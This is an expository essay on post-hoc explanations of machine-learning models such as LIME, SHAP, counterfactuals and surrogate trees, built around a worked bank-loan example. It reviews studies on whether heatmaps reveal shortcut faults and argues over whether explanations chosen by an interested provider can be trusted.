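# Post-hoc explanations of AI models in cooperative and adversarial settings

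## What is a post-hoc explanation, and when do the explainer's interests matter?

A post-hoc explanation describes why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. Someone produces it after training, using a separate tool that leaves the model unchanged. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules. Post-hoc methods are appealing mainly because they let a developer train whichever model predicts best and explain it afterwards.

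A bank might train a model on the records of past borrowers to score loan applicants. For each applicant, the model turns about twenty facts, called features (such as income, debts, missed payments and postcode), into a score between 0 and 100. The bank lends to anyone who scores 50 or more. The model is a black box, meaning that nobody can tell the reason for a score by looking at its inner workings. Even a small model can be a black box. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a deliberately small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and it still had 941 weights.

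A woman who earns £30,000 applies to a bank, scores 30 and is refused. She asks why, and the bank may have to answer, since US law has long required the "principal reason" explanations that Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) discuss in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. The bank is the provider because it controls the model and supplies the explanation. The applicant is the recipient. An examiner is a regulator or auditor who checks the model or its explanations on other people's behalf.

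### LIME

A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for its contribution. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The bank's model may respond to income and debt in some tangled way across the whole population, but close to one applicant it may be nearly flat, and there a plain weighted sum can stand in for it. LIME finds that weighted sum by feeding made-up applicants to the model and fitting a line to the scores that come back. Formally, it picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

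$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the bank's model, $x$ is the refused applicant, $z$ is a made-up applicant and $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets less like $x$, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps $g$ short enough to read.

For tables of personal data the public software fills in this recipe in a particular way, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) set out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. With the default settings it runs like this:

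1. Cut each feature into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the records in some dataset. Say £30,000 falls in the lowest quarter of incomes.
2. Make up 5,000 applicants. For each feature, pick one of the four ranges at random and draw a value from inside it, paying no attention to the other features.
3. Run every made-up applicant through the bank's model and record the score.
4. Rewrite each made-up applicant as a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever he or she falls in the same range as the real applicant.
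5. Give each row a weight that falls with the number of zeros in it.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression of the scores on the ones and zeros, and report the largest coefficients.

The applicant might then read that "income below £32,000" took 14 points off her score.

Because step 2 draws every feature independently, it produces people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years at the same employer, and the explanation depends partly on how the model scores them. The explanation is also only loosely "local". A made-up applicant who differs from the real one in $k$ features has weight $\exp(-k/2\nu^2)$, where the bandwidth $\nu$ is $\sqrt{0.75d}$ by default and $d$ is the number of features. When $k=d$, the weight is $\exp(-2/3)$, or about 0.51, so a made-up applicant who falls outside the real one's range on every feature still counts about half as much as one who matches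 her on all of them.

Garreau and von Luxburg also worked out what the coefficients converge to as the number of made-up applicants grows. The formula is simplest when the bandwidth is so large that all the weights are equal. You then get the coefficient for the lowest income range by subtracting the mean score of all the made-up applicants from the mean score of those in that range and multiplying the difference by 4/3. The formula is more complicated at the default bandwidth.

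### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Treat the features as the players and the score as the winnings. Add the features one at a time, note how much the score moves when each one joins, and average that movement over every possible order of joining. For feature $i$ out of a set $F$, this gives

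$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

A model usually cannot run with half its inputs missing, so the absent features need substitute values. The easiest method to work through by hand, described in *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019), is to take the missing values from one chosen comparison person. Suppose the bank's model reads only two features, each with two possible values, and scores people as follows.

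| Income | Missed a payment? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | no | 80 |
| £30,000 | no | 60 |
| £45,000 | yes | 70 |
| £30,000 | yes | 30 |

The refused applicant is in the bottom row. The gap to explain between her and the man in the top row is 30 − 80 = −50 points.

Switching income first lowers the score from 80 to 60 (−20), and then switching the payment record lowers it from 60 to 30 (−30). In the other order, switching the payment record lowers the score from 80 to 70 (−10), and then switching income lowers it from 70 to 30 (−40). Averaged over the two orders, income's contribution is (−20 − 40)/2 = −30 and the payment record's is (−30 − 10)/2 = −20. These add up to −50, the total change in the score. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy.

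Neither order gives the "real" contribution of income, because the model's penalty for low income and a missed payment together is larger than the sum of the separate penalties. Averaging the two orders splits the extra penalty evenly between the two features. With twenty features there are about a million subsets to try, so the software approximates. One version, Kernel SHAP, runs a weighted regression much like LIME's, with weights chosen to produce the Shapley values.

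Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of this additive kind that satisfy local accuracy and two other reasonable conditions: an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's number does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof takes the rule for filling in absent features as given, and there are several such rules, so it does not settle which attribution is correct.

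Merrick and Taly use a toy hiring model for a removals firm to show how much the values given to absent features can change an explanation. The model recommends every man and no woman, ignoring whether the applicant can lift. In their invented population, 90% of applicants are men and every good lifter is a man. Suppose the score being explained is that of a man who lifts well. If absent features take values typical of people who share his known features, as in the original definition of SHAP, then learning that he lifts well reveals that he is male, and the two features get 0.05 each. If absent features take values from the whole population, as in Kernel SHAP, being male gets 0.10 and lifting gets nothing. Someone looking for sex discrimination would read those two explanations very differently.

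### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received a different decision. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They think such explanations could help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. None of these purposes requires the bank to disclose how the model works.

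The usual definition, as *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) puts it, is the "closest" input with a different outcome. Finding it is a search. Wachter and colleagues look for the input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the score wanted and $d$ measures how far $x'$ is from the real applicant. The search raises $\lambda$ until $f(x')$ is near enough to $y'$.

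The explanation then depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues tried two distance measures on their law-school network. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an admission test score of 39, the network predicted slightly above-average results. They searched for the nearest student with an exactly average prediction. Using plain squared distance, they found one with a grade average of 1.5 and almost the same test score. When they rescaled each feature by how much it varies in the data, the nearest student had a grade average of 3.0 and a test score of 34.

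Even with the distance fixed, there may be several answers. In the table above, the refused applicant would have got her loan with an income of £45,000 (score 70) or with a clean payment record (score 60). The bank could truthfully give her either answer.

### Surrogates and fidelity

LIME's weighted sum is an example of a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and offered as its explanation. LIME's surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one applicant, while a global surrogate covers all applicants. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), for instance, turns a black box into a decision tree, a branching series of questions with an answer at the end of each branch. The bank could do the same by running thousands of applications through its model, recording the decisions, and training a small tree to predict those decisions rather than whether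 the borrowers repaid.

The standard measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate gives the same output as the model:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i) = g(x_i)\bigr]$$

When the output is a score and exact agreement is too strict a standard, researchers report the typical size of the error, as *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) does for local surrogates. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports a fidelity of 0.91 on Adult, a widely used set of US census records for predicting income. That network was trained with a penalty that pushed it towards tree-like behaviour, so an ordinary black box might well score lower.

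High fidelity means that a surrogate's predictions usually match the model's, but *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out that this does not guarantee that the two reach their predictions in the same way. For example, if richer and poorer applicants live in different parts of town, a surrogate that uses only income can agree with a model that uses only postcode on most applicants. Fidelity also doesn't show which applicants the two disagree on. At 91% fidelity, the surrogate's prediction differs from the model's for 90 applicants in every thousand, and all 90 could come from one neighbourhood.

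### Cooperative and adversarial settings

All of these methods work the same way whoever runs them, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that how far anyone relies on the result should depend on who runs them.

In a cooperative setting, the provider and the recipient of an explanation both want the most accurate account of the model they can get. Bordt and colleagues' main examples are debugging and scientific discovery. One of the bank's own developers who runs SHAP on last month's refusals is also in a cooperative setting. She wants to know if the model relies on something irrelevant, and an explanation that made the model look better than it is would waste her time.

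In an adversarial setting, the explainer's interests conflict with those of the person receiving the explanation. For example, a bank may refuse an applicant who suspects discrimination and wants to contest the decision. The bank knows she may use its explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer explanations that leave her nothing to contest. Bordt and colleagues argue from this incentive that post-hoc explanations fail in such settings.

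The setting is adversarial because the bank gains if the applicant believes its model is fair, whether or not it is. Calling it adversarial does not imply that the bank is doing anything wrong, since a bank with a fair model has the same incentive. Honest and dishonest banks would both like to give the same reassuring explanation, which is why the recipient has trouble telling them apart.

Many cases are mixed. Bordt and colleagues class a company that makes skin-cancer software as cooperative because it works closely with the doctors who use it, but elsewhere they call medical diagnosis cooperative only "to a degree". That qualification seems right. Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, observe that programmer, doctor and patient all want to catch cancer early, and on an ordinary working day probably no other interest matters. But the company also sells the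 software. When the hospital is deciding whether to renew the contract, or a patient sues over a missed melanoma, the company gains if the doctors believe that the software relies on the right features.

In the loan case, the bank and the applicant do share some interests. A bank loses money by refusing people who would have repaid, so if someone mistyped the applicant's income, both want to find the error. Their interests diverge when the question is whether the model discriminates. So it makes more sense to classify a setting by the claim in dispute than by the parties.

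How long the parties deal with each other also matters. Bordt and colleagues note that a provider in a long exchange has a reason to explain correctly, because it would lose trust later if its explanation were wrong, and that this reason disappears in a one-off exchange. For example, a hospital that renews its licence every year can punish a vendor that misled it by not renewing, whereas an applicant refused by one bank usually goes to another.

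### Evidential weight

An interested party's word can still be worth something, and it helps to have a way of saying how much. Call an explanation clean if it gives no noticeable weight to sex, ethnicity or an obvious stand-in for them. The evidential weight of a clean explanation, for the claim that the model is fair, is a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{clean explanation} \mid \text{fair model})}{P(\text{clean explanation} \mid \text{discriminatory model})}$$

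Suppose, with invented figures, that a fair model yields a clean explanation 90% of the time and a discriminatory model does so 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an examiner who sees a clean explanation should multiply her odds that the model is fair by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If she started at even odds, she ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. If she started at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, she ends at 3 to 4, or about 43%, and should still think the model is more likely discriminatory than fair.

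An explanation that is not clean would shift her odds more than a clean one. Fair models produce one 10% of the time and discriminatory models 70% of the time, so seeing one would multiply her odds that the model is discriminatory by seven.

The 90% is informative only when compared with the 30% of discriminatory models that also come out clean. If that figure were also 90%, the ratio would be 1 and the examiner would learn nothing. The main question in an adversarial setting is therefore how easily a provider with something to hide can raise the 30%.

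Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the person's treatment depended on race, but that one that leaves race unchanged cannot be evidence that race was irrelevant. They are right that the second kind is not proof, but it can be weak evidence. Suppose an honest search finds a counterfactual that changes race in 30% of the cases where race matters and in none where it does not. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, in favour of irrelevance. This depends on the search being honest. A bank that defines distance so that changing race counts as an enormous step can reduce the 30% to nearly zero, and the ratio to nearly 1.

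### What the provider chooses

The distance measure is one of several choices left to the provider. Barocas and colleagues wrote that explanations of this kind leave decision makers with "unchecked power", and Bordt and colleagues divide the provider's freedom into four parts.

Training a model involves many decisions, such as the type of model and its internal settings. Different decisions can lead to models that are about equally accurate but draw the line between acceptance and refusal in different places, and an explanation depends on exactly where that line runs. The bank can then explain the model with LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual or a global surrogate, and no rule of logic makes one preferable to the others. Each method also has its own settings, such as LIME's bandwidth, SHAP's rule for absent features or the size of a surrogate tree.

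Finally, the explanation depends on the reference data, the data points with which an attribution method compares the case it explains. In the worked example this was one man earning £45,000 with no missed payments, and income (−30) came out as a larger cause of the refusal than the missed payment (−20). Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with a successful borrower who also earns £30,000, has never missed a payment and scores 60. Their incomes are the same, so income gets 0 and the missed payment gets the whole −30. The model is the same and the arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the second explanation no longer attributes any of the refusal to her low income.

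## How well do these explanations serve developers who want to find faults?

Bordt and colleagues call post-hoc explanations useful for debugging and scientific discovery, but their experiments show only how much explanations can vary. Evidence that explanations help developers has to come from other work.

Disagreement between explanation methods probably harms a developer less than it harms an applicant. Suppose the bank's developer runs two methods on a refused application. LIME attributes the refusal to low income, and SHAP attributes it to the column that records which branch took the application. Methods often disagree like this. The applicant would see only the explanation the bank chose, but the developer sees both and can test them on the model. She can change only the branch code on a thousand old applications and see whether the scores change. If they do, she can retrain the model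 without that column and check whether it predicts repayment any worse. If the SHAP explanation was misleading, she has wasted only an afternoon testing it.

A developer looking for faults treats each explanation as a hypothesis about the model, so having several helps her. Bordt and colleagues agree that many different counterfactuals can be beneficial in a cooperative setting. The applicant in the worked example would have got her loan with a higher income or with a clean payment record, and a developer learns something about the model from both answers.

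Testing protects her only from false leads. If no explanation points to the branch code, she has nothing to test and the fault stays in the model. She also learns only about the model, which may not match the world. Bordt and colleagues imagine a disease whose cause, such as smoking, is missing from the data. An explanation might point to age instead. Changing the patients' ages would confirm that the model uses age, but a scientist who concluded that age causes the disease would still be wrong.

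### Faults that researchers found with heatmaps

The best-known success comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading the faces of the people who asked him questions, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). A model does something similar when it relies on a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a cue that happens to go with the right answer in its training data.

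Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type of model, on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate. The researchers then explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that passes the model's output back through the model until every pixel has a share of it. The shares add up to the output, and you can display them as a heatmap.

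On a picture of a horse, the network's heatmap was brightest over the horse and rider, while the older model's was brightest over the bottom left corner, where a tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older model could no longer recognise the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model called it a horse.

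The network had a fault of its own. It had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes. The network accepts only square pictures, so software pads the edges of the others, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. People who looked through heatmaps for all twenty classes of object missed the fault. The researchers found it only when they used a clustering program to group the heatmaps by similarity. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

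In both cases, researchers proved the fault by changing the picture, and they used the heatmap to choose what to change. This helped because nobody would otherwise have checked the corners of ten thousand photographs. But these are showcase examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often a heatmap misses a fault or suggests one that isn't there. To measure that, researchers have to plant the faults themselves.

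### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network got 97% of test pictures right when they showed only sky or bamboo, so it had learned the backgrounds.

They then ran fifteen attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, and compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that puts all the importance on the background. They measured structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. Against a more relaxed ideal, which gives more weight to the parts of the background that light up when there is no animal, all fifteen scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The stricter scores are probably the better guide, since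 the relaxed ideal is itself made using an attribution, but even by those scores most methods picked up the background.

The explanations did much worse on other faults. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the heatmaps two models gave for the same picture, one trained with the right label and the other with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could hardly use the heatmaps to find the bad labels. Some methods also gave nearly the same heatmap after the researchers replaced the weights in the network's upper layers with random numbers.

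Fifty-four people then acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median rating for the model that relied on backgrounds was 2 or 3, depending on the method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. They rejected the model with the wrong labels more firmly, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. This is discouraging because a model that uses a shortcut often predicts correctly until deployment, and developers most need heatmaps while the predictions are still correct.

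The fault in that study was also very visible. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the developer doesn't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of pictures. The tasks were judging age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. They counted a model as faulty if adding the planted signal to other pictures switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

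The table gives the range of structural similarity across four attribution methods for the hospital tag. The ideal heatmap here puts all the importance on the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model with the tag in view, against the ideal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Sound model with the tag in view, against the ideal | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
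| Faulty model against sound model, no tag in view | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row is the favourable case, in which the developer suspects the tag and looks at pictures that contain it. The second row shows why she still needs to test what she sees. On the dog pictures, the heatmaps from a model that ignored the tag resembled the ideal almost as closely as those from a model that relied on it. With the simplest method, which uses the model's raw gradient, the model that ignored the tag scored higher (0.76 against 0.71).

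The third row represents a developer who has never thought of the tag and looks only at ordinary pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert her. The numbers support this less clearly, since they describe scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and for three of the four methods the heatmaps of the two models were only about that similar. But a developer has only the one model, with no sound version to compare it with, and seeing a different heatmap would not lead her to think of hospital tags. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

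They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people who saw only a faulty model's predictions gave it a median rating of 4 out of 5, and people who also saw an explanation gave it 3. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median stayed at 3 for heatmaps but fell to 2 for TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as stripes.

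Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these similarity scores are very hard to interpret. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row of the table, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple drawn shapes, then trained the classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of model had produced it. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on heatmaps from models not used in its training, compared with 50% for guessing. It did well even on pictures without the planted signal, as long as they came from the class paired with that signal when the faulty models were trained.

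So the heatmaps contain information about the fault that people often can't see. But the bank's developer probably couldn't extract it, because the classifier learned from 70 models that all had the fault, and anyone who could build such a collection would already know what to look for.

### Does a bright spot mean that the model relies on it?

In *Feature salience*, the most direct challenge to the horse example, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so it didn't help to tell them apart. In the third, there were no watermarks. The networks from the first condition used the watermark. Their score for ranking dogs above cats, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark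 was uninformative.

Across five attribution methods, the presence of a watermark in the picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how brightly that area lit up, while whether the watermark had gone with one class in training explained at most 3%. If heatmaps revealed what a model has learned, the watermark would have been much brighter for the networks trained with that association than for the others. It lit up even for networks trained without watermarks. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all.

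A bright watermark was nearly as likely to appear when the model did not use the watermark as when it relied on it, so it was almost no evidence of reliance (the likelihood ratio was close to 1). Two of the five methods were versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, with the same settings Lapuschkin and colleagues had used.

This doesn't overturn the finding about the horses, because the cut-and-paste test would be convincing without any heatmap. Visual prominence can't fully explain the horse heatmaps either, since the neural network's heatmap stayed on the horse and rider even with the tag in plain view. Clark and colleagues also ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a class, which a careful developer might check. But developers now have good reason not to treat a bright spot as a finding without testing it.

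Other recent work tries to give developers more than individual heatmaps to inspect. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to specific regions of training pictures, and report that this exposes shortcuts that conventional attributions miss. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) objects that most researchers inspect heatmaps one picture at a time without a statistical test, and proposes comparing how several models rank the regions of a picture across a whole dataset. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) still describes the evidence from user studies as mixed on whether explanations help the people who use them. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, count debugging among the uses that have proved difficult, and their theorem limits explanations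 given in good faith as much as any others.

### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as statistics of a function. They summarize a complicated model as a mean summarizes a thousand incomes. SHAP reduces the model to one number per feature, and LIME and counterfactuals also reduce it to something small. The paper puts error rates and fairness measures in the same category.

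On this view, a statistic is useful if it has an interpretation, meaning that it captures some intuitive idea and we know how the two are related. Counterfactuals have one, because they show what would have to change for the decision to be different. Feature attributions are supposed to show which features are important, but the methods give very different results, so they can't all be capturing the same idea.

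The paper describes two ways to argue that a formula captures an idea. One is to show that several independent attempts to define the idea are equivalent, as happened with the mathematical definitions of what a computer can compute. The other is to list the properties that any good formula must have and prove that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee's proof about Shapley values looks like the second kind, but it leaves open how to fill in absent features.

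People often misread even statistics with a clear meaning, for instance by taking a p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The authors are not surprised that people also misread attributions, for instance by assuming that a feature with an attribution of zero is irrelevant. They expect most explanations to help experts more than the general public, which favours the developer over the loan applicant.

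They advise starting from a specific question and using a statistic that answers it directly, if there is one. If a developer wants to know whether, among applicants who would have repaid, her model refuses women more often than men, she should calculate the refusal rate for each group. An explanation might then help her find out why the rates differ.

This seems right for drawing conclusions, but it may be too strict for finding leads. A method that usually pointed to the real fault would be worth running even if nobody could say what its numbers meant. Tests with planted faults suggest that how often a method points to the real fault depends heavily on the fault and on whether the developer already suspects it.

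This result weakens the favourable half of the claim. Attributions work best when the developer already suspects a particular fault, but she can then usually test for it without them. They are least useful when she doesn't know what to look for. The evidence supports using them to decide what to test next, especially in photographs, which have too many regions to try one by one. It doesn't support concluding that a model has no faults because its explanations look sensible.

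All of these experiments used images, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to other kinds of data. The bank's developer may need attributions less than these experiments suggest, because her model uses about twenty named columns and she can shuffle them one at a time to see how the scores change.

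## Why might explanations fail when provider and recipient have opposing interests?

The bank's developer can check an explanation against the model whenever she likes. The refused applicant usually has only the explanation, and the bank chose it. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an explanation is of little or no use to her, even if the bank never tells a lie. In outline, their argument goes like this:

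1. A recipient can use an explanation to contest a decision, to do better next time, or to judge whether to trust the provider, only if the explanation is correct.
2. A complicated black-box model has no uniquely correct explanation for a decision.
3. Several defensible explanations usually exist, and they differ in ways that matter to the recipient.
4. The provider picks which one to give.
5. In an adversarial setting, the provider prefers an explanation that leaves the recipient nothing to contest.
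6. So the recipient will tend to get an explanation she can't contest, whether or not the decision was a good one.

Some of these premises are conceptual and some are empirical.

An explanation's usefulness depends on its correctness because of what explanations are for. Bordt and colleagues found that lawmakers and philosophers want them mainly to build trust and to enable people to act. A false explanation serves neither aim. If a bank wrongly blames an applicant's income for its refusal, she may work overtime for a year and get refused again. The hope that explanations build trust comes from how we deal with human experts. We ask for their reasons, check them, and trust the experts more if the reasons keep proving correct. An applicant who gets one explanation and can't check it has no basis for that kind of trust.

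The claim that no explanation is uniquely correct is also conceptual. In the worked example, 20 of the 50 points to be explained belong to neither feature on its own. Shapley values split them evenly, but nothing in the model requires an even split. Bordt and colleagues add that you could measure a feature's importance by retraining the model without it, or by calculating how far its value would have to move to change the decision. These approaches are all reasonable, but they give different answers. Even an expert with full access to the model would find no single correct answer.

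How much the defensible explanations differ is an empirical question. Bordt and colleagues often found large differences in simulations on standard datasets, but a bank with a simpler model would have less room to choose. If the model only added separate penalties for low income and a missed payment, there would be no combined effect to divide between the two.

Whether the provider can choose the explanation method depends on the law. Under official guidance on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Bordt and colleagues read it, companies should find "simple ways" to tell people the rationale for an automated decision, without necessarily disclosing the algorithm. That lets the company choose the method. The claim about the provider's preference is an assumption about incentives, plausible when the dispute is about discrimination.

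I have stated the argument as they present it, but it uses "correct" in two senses.

Several explanations of the same decision can be true. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that "£45,000 would have been enough", even if a clean payment record would also have been enough. Any true explanation of this kind may help her do better next time. To contest the decision, however, she needs the explanation that shows the fault, if there is one. The argument is therefore strongest for contesting, because the bank can leave out the fault without saying anything false.

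### Selection without fraud

A dishonest bank could make up its SHAP values, or build a model that behaves differently when explanation software queries it. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner could, in principle, catch some of these tricks by reading the source code, but their argument doesn't depend on the bank using them.

Suppose the bank's analyst runs SHAP with three sets of reference data and reports the run in which postcode matters least. The examiner reads the code and finds a standard software package with sensible settings. She reruns it and gets the same numbers. To object, she would have to show that one of the other reference sets was the right one, and the bank could ask what makes it right. The choice of model raises the same problem. Bordt and colleagues ask how an examiner could argue that a network's settings are inappropriate if the network does well on the bank's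 own data.

This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it. An analyst acting in good faith who adjusts the settings whenever an explanation looks odd, and stops when it looks sensible, will probably end up with a flattering one. The philosopher Sullivan (2024) uses the term "explanation hacking" in *SIDEs* for exploiting the flexibility of these methods to show people only agreeable explanations.

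Bordt and colleagues contrast an algorithm's explanation with the evidence of a witness, whom a court expects to tell the truth. The other side's lawyer can also ask the witness about anything left out, but the applicant has no equivalent way to question an explanation. An examiner can test whether an explanation is consistent with the model's prediction, but Raidl and colleagues describe this as a check of weak "sincerity" that would miss more sophisticated deceptions. If an analyst chose the SHAP run they preferred, its explanation would easily pass this check.

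### The comparison with clustering

Bordt and colleagues compare explaining a model to clustering, the task of sorting records into groups when there are no correct groups to copy. You can sort a deck of cards by suit or by rank, and it makes little sense to ask which is more correct. They think the same is true of two reasonable post-hoc explanations.

LIME and SHAP measure different properties of a model, so a specialist might not expect them to agree. Bordt and colleagues say this supports their argument, because the applicant gets one set of numbers labelled "explanation" and is unlikely to know which property it measures.

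The comparison also helps to explain why ambiguity does less damage in a cooperative setting. A card player who collects runs of one suit has a good reason to sort by suit, just as a developer who suspects a particular fault has a good reason to prefer the method most likely to show it. A shared purpose can settle which method to use even when there is no ground truth, but the bank and the applicant have no shared purpose when they disagree about discrimination.

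Even without one true reason, some explanations are worse than others. Bordt and colleagues themselves say that sanity checks can rule out bad methods, such as those whose output hardly depends on the model. In the worked example, if you compare the applicant with the man on £45,000, income gets somewhere between −20 and −40, whatever proportion you use to divide the leftover 20 points between the two features, so you can also rule out an explanation that calls income irrelevant.

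The bank can reduce income's contribution to zero by comparing the applicant with a borrower who earns the same. This answers a different question, namely why she scored lower than someone with her income. Both answers are true, and the zero misleads her only if she doesn't know about the comparison. So there seem to be many correct explanations, each answering a different question, rather than none. The bank still has an advantage because it picks the question, but the applicant can ask for something specific, such as which person or group the bank compared her with.

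Bordt and colleagues limit their claims to local explanations, which describe one decision about one person, and to models trained on tabular data with dozens or hundreds of features. Their argument doesn't directly cover images, text or global surrogates, though a bank could presumably choose between surrogate trees too. They expect that much of their criticism doesn't apply to models simple enough to read directly, but they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings.

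### Do people explain themselves any better?

People also make up reasons for their decisions after the fact. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Without knowing it, a loan officer may form a view within seconds and favour a well-dressed applicant over a dishevelled one. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then look for a precedent.

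They support a right to an explanation, but think it should cover the sort of reasons people give each other, which are usually short and leave out the workings of the brain. They object to proposals to require much more of machines. In 2018, for example, a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions.

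Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, it is a mistake to worry that AI systems should be more transparent. You can accept the first premise and still reject the second. If loan officers can't say why they refuse applicants, perhaps both loan officers and models should be more transparent.

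The reply has limited force against the ambiguity argument because it addresses a different complaint, that nobody can see how a model works. Bordt and colleagues object that an interested party picks the explanation. The judge who looks for a precedent after deciding does something very similar, so the example extends their argument to people. It also suggests a reason to let losing parties appeal to another court, which need not accept the first judge's reasons.

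The reply is more persuasive about what to do next. Bordt and colleagues say that if the law requires strong explanations, banks can't use black boxes and would have to use simple models. But if the bank turned to loan officers instead, and their stated reasons were no more reliable than the black box's explanations, the applicant would gain no transparency.

A model's explanation is easier to select than a person's, but also easier to test if the bank allows it. The bank can run SHAP under a hundred settings and keep the result that suits it best, which a loan officer can't do with his own memory. But someone with access to the model can also resubmit an application with only the postcode changed to see whether the decision changes, while a loan officer may remember the first application.

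Other philosophers more directly reject equal treatment of algorithms and people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. *What we owe to decision-subjects* argues that using automated systems sometimes violates a duty to give a person's case proper consideration. If so, the applicant could have a complaint even if the bank's explanation was as good as any loan officer's.

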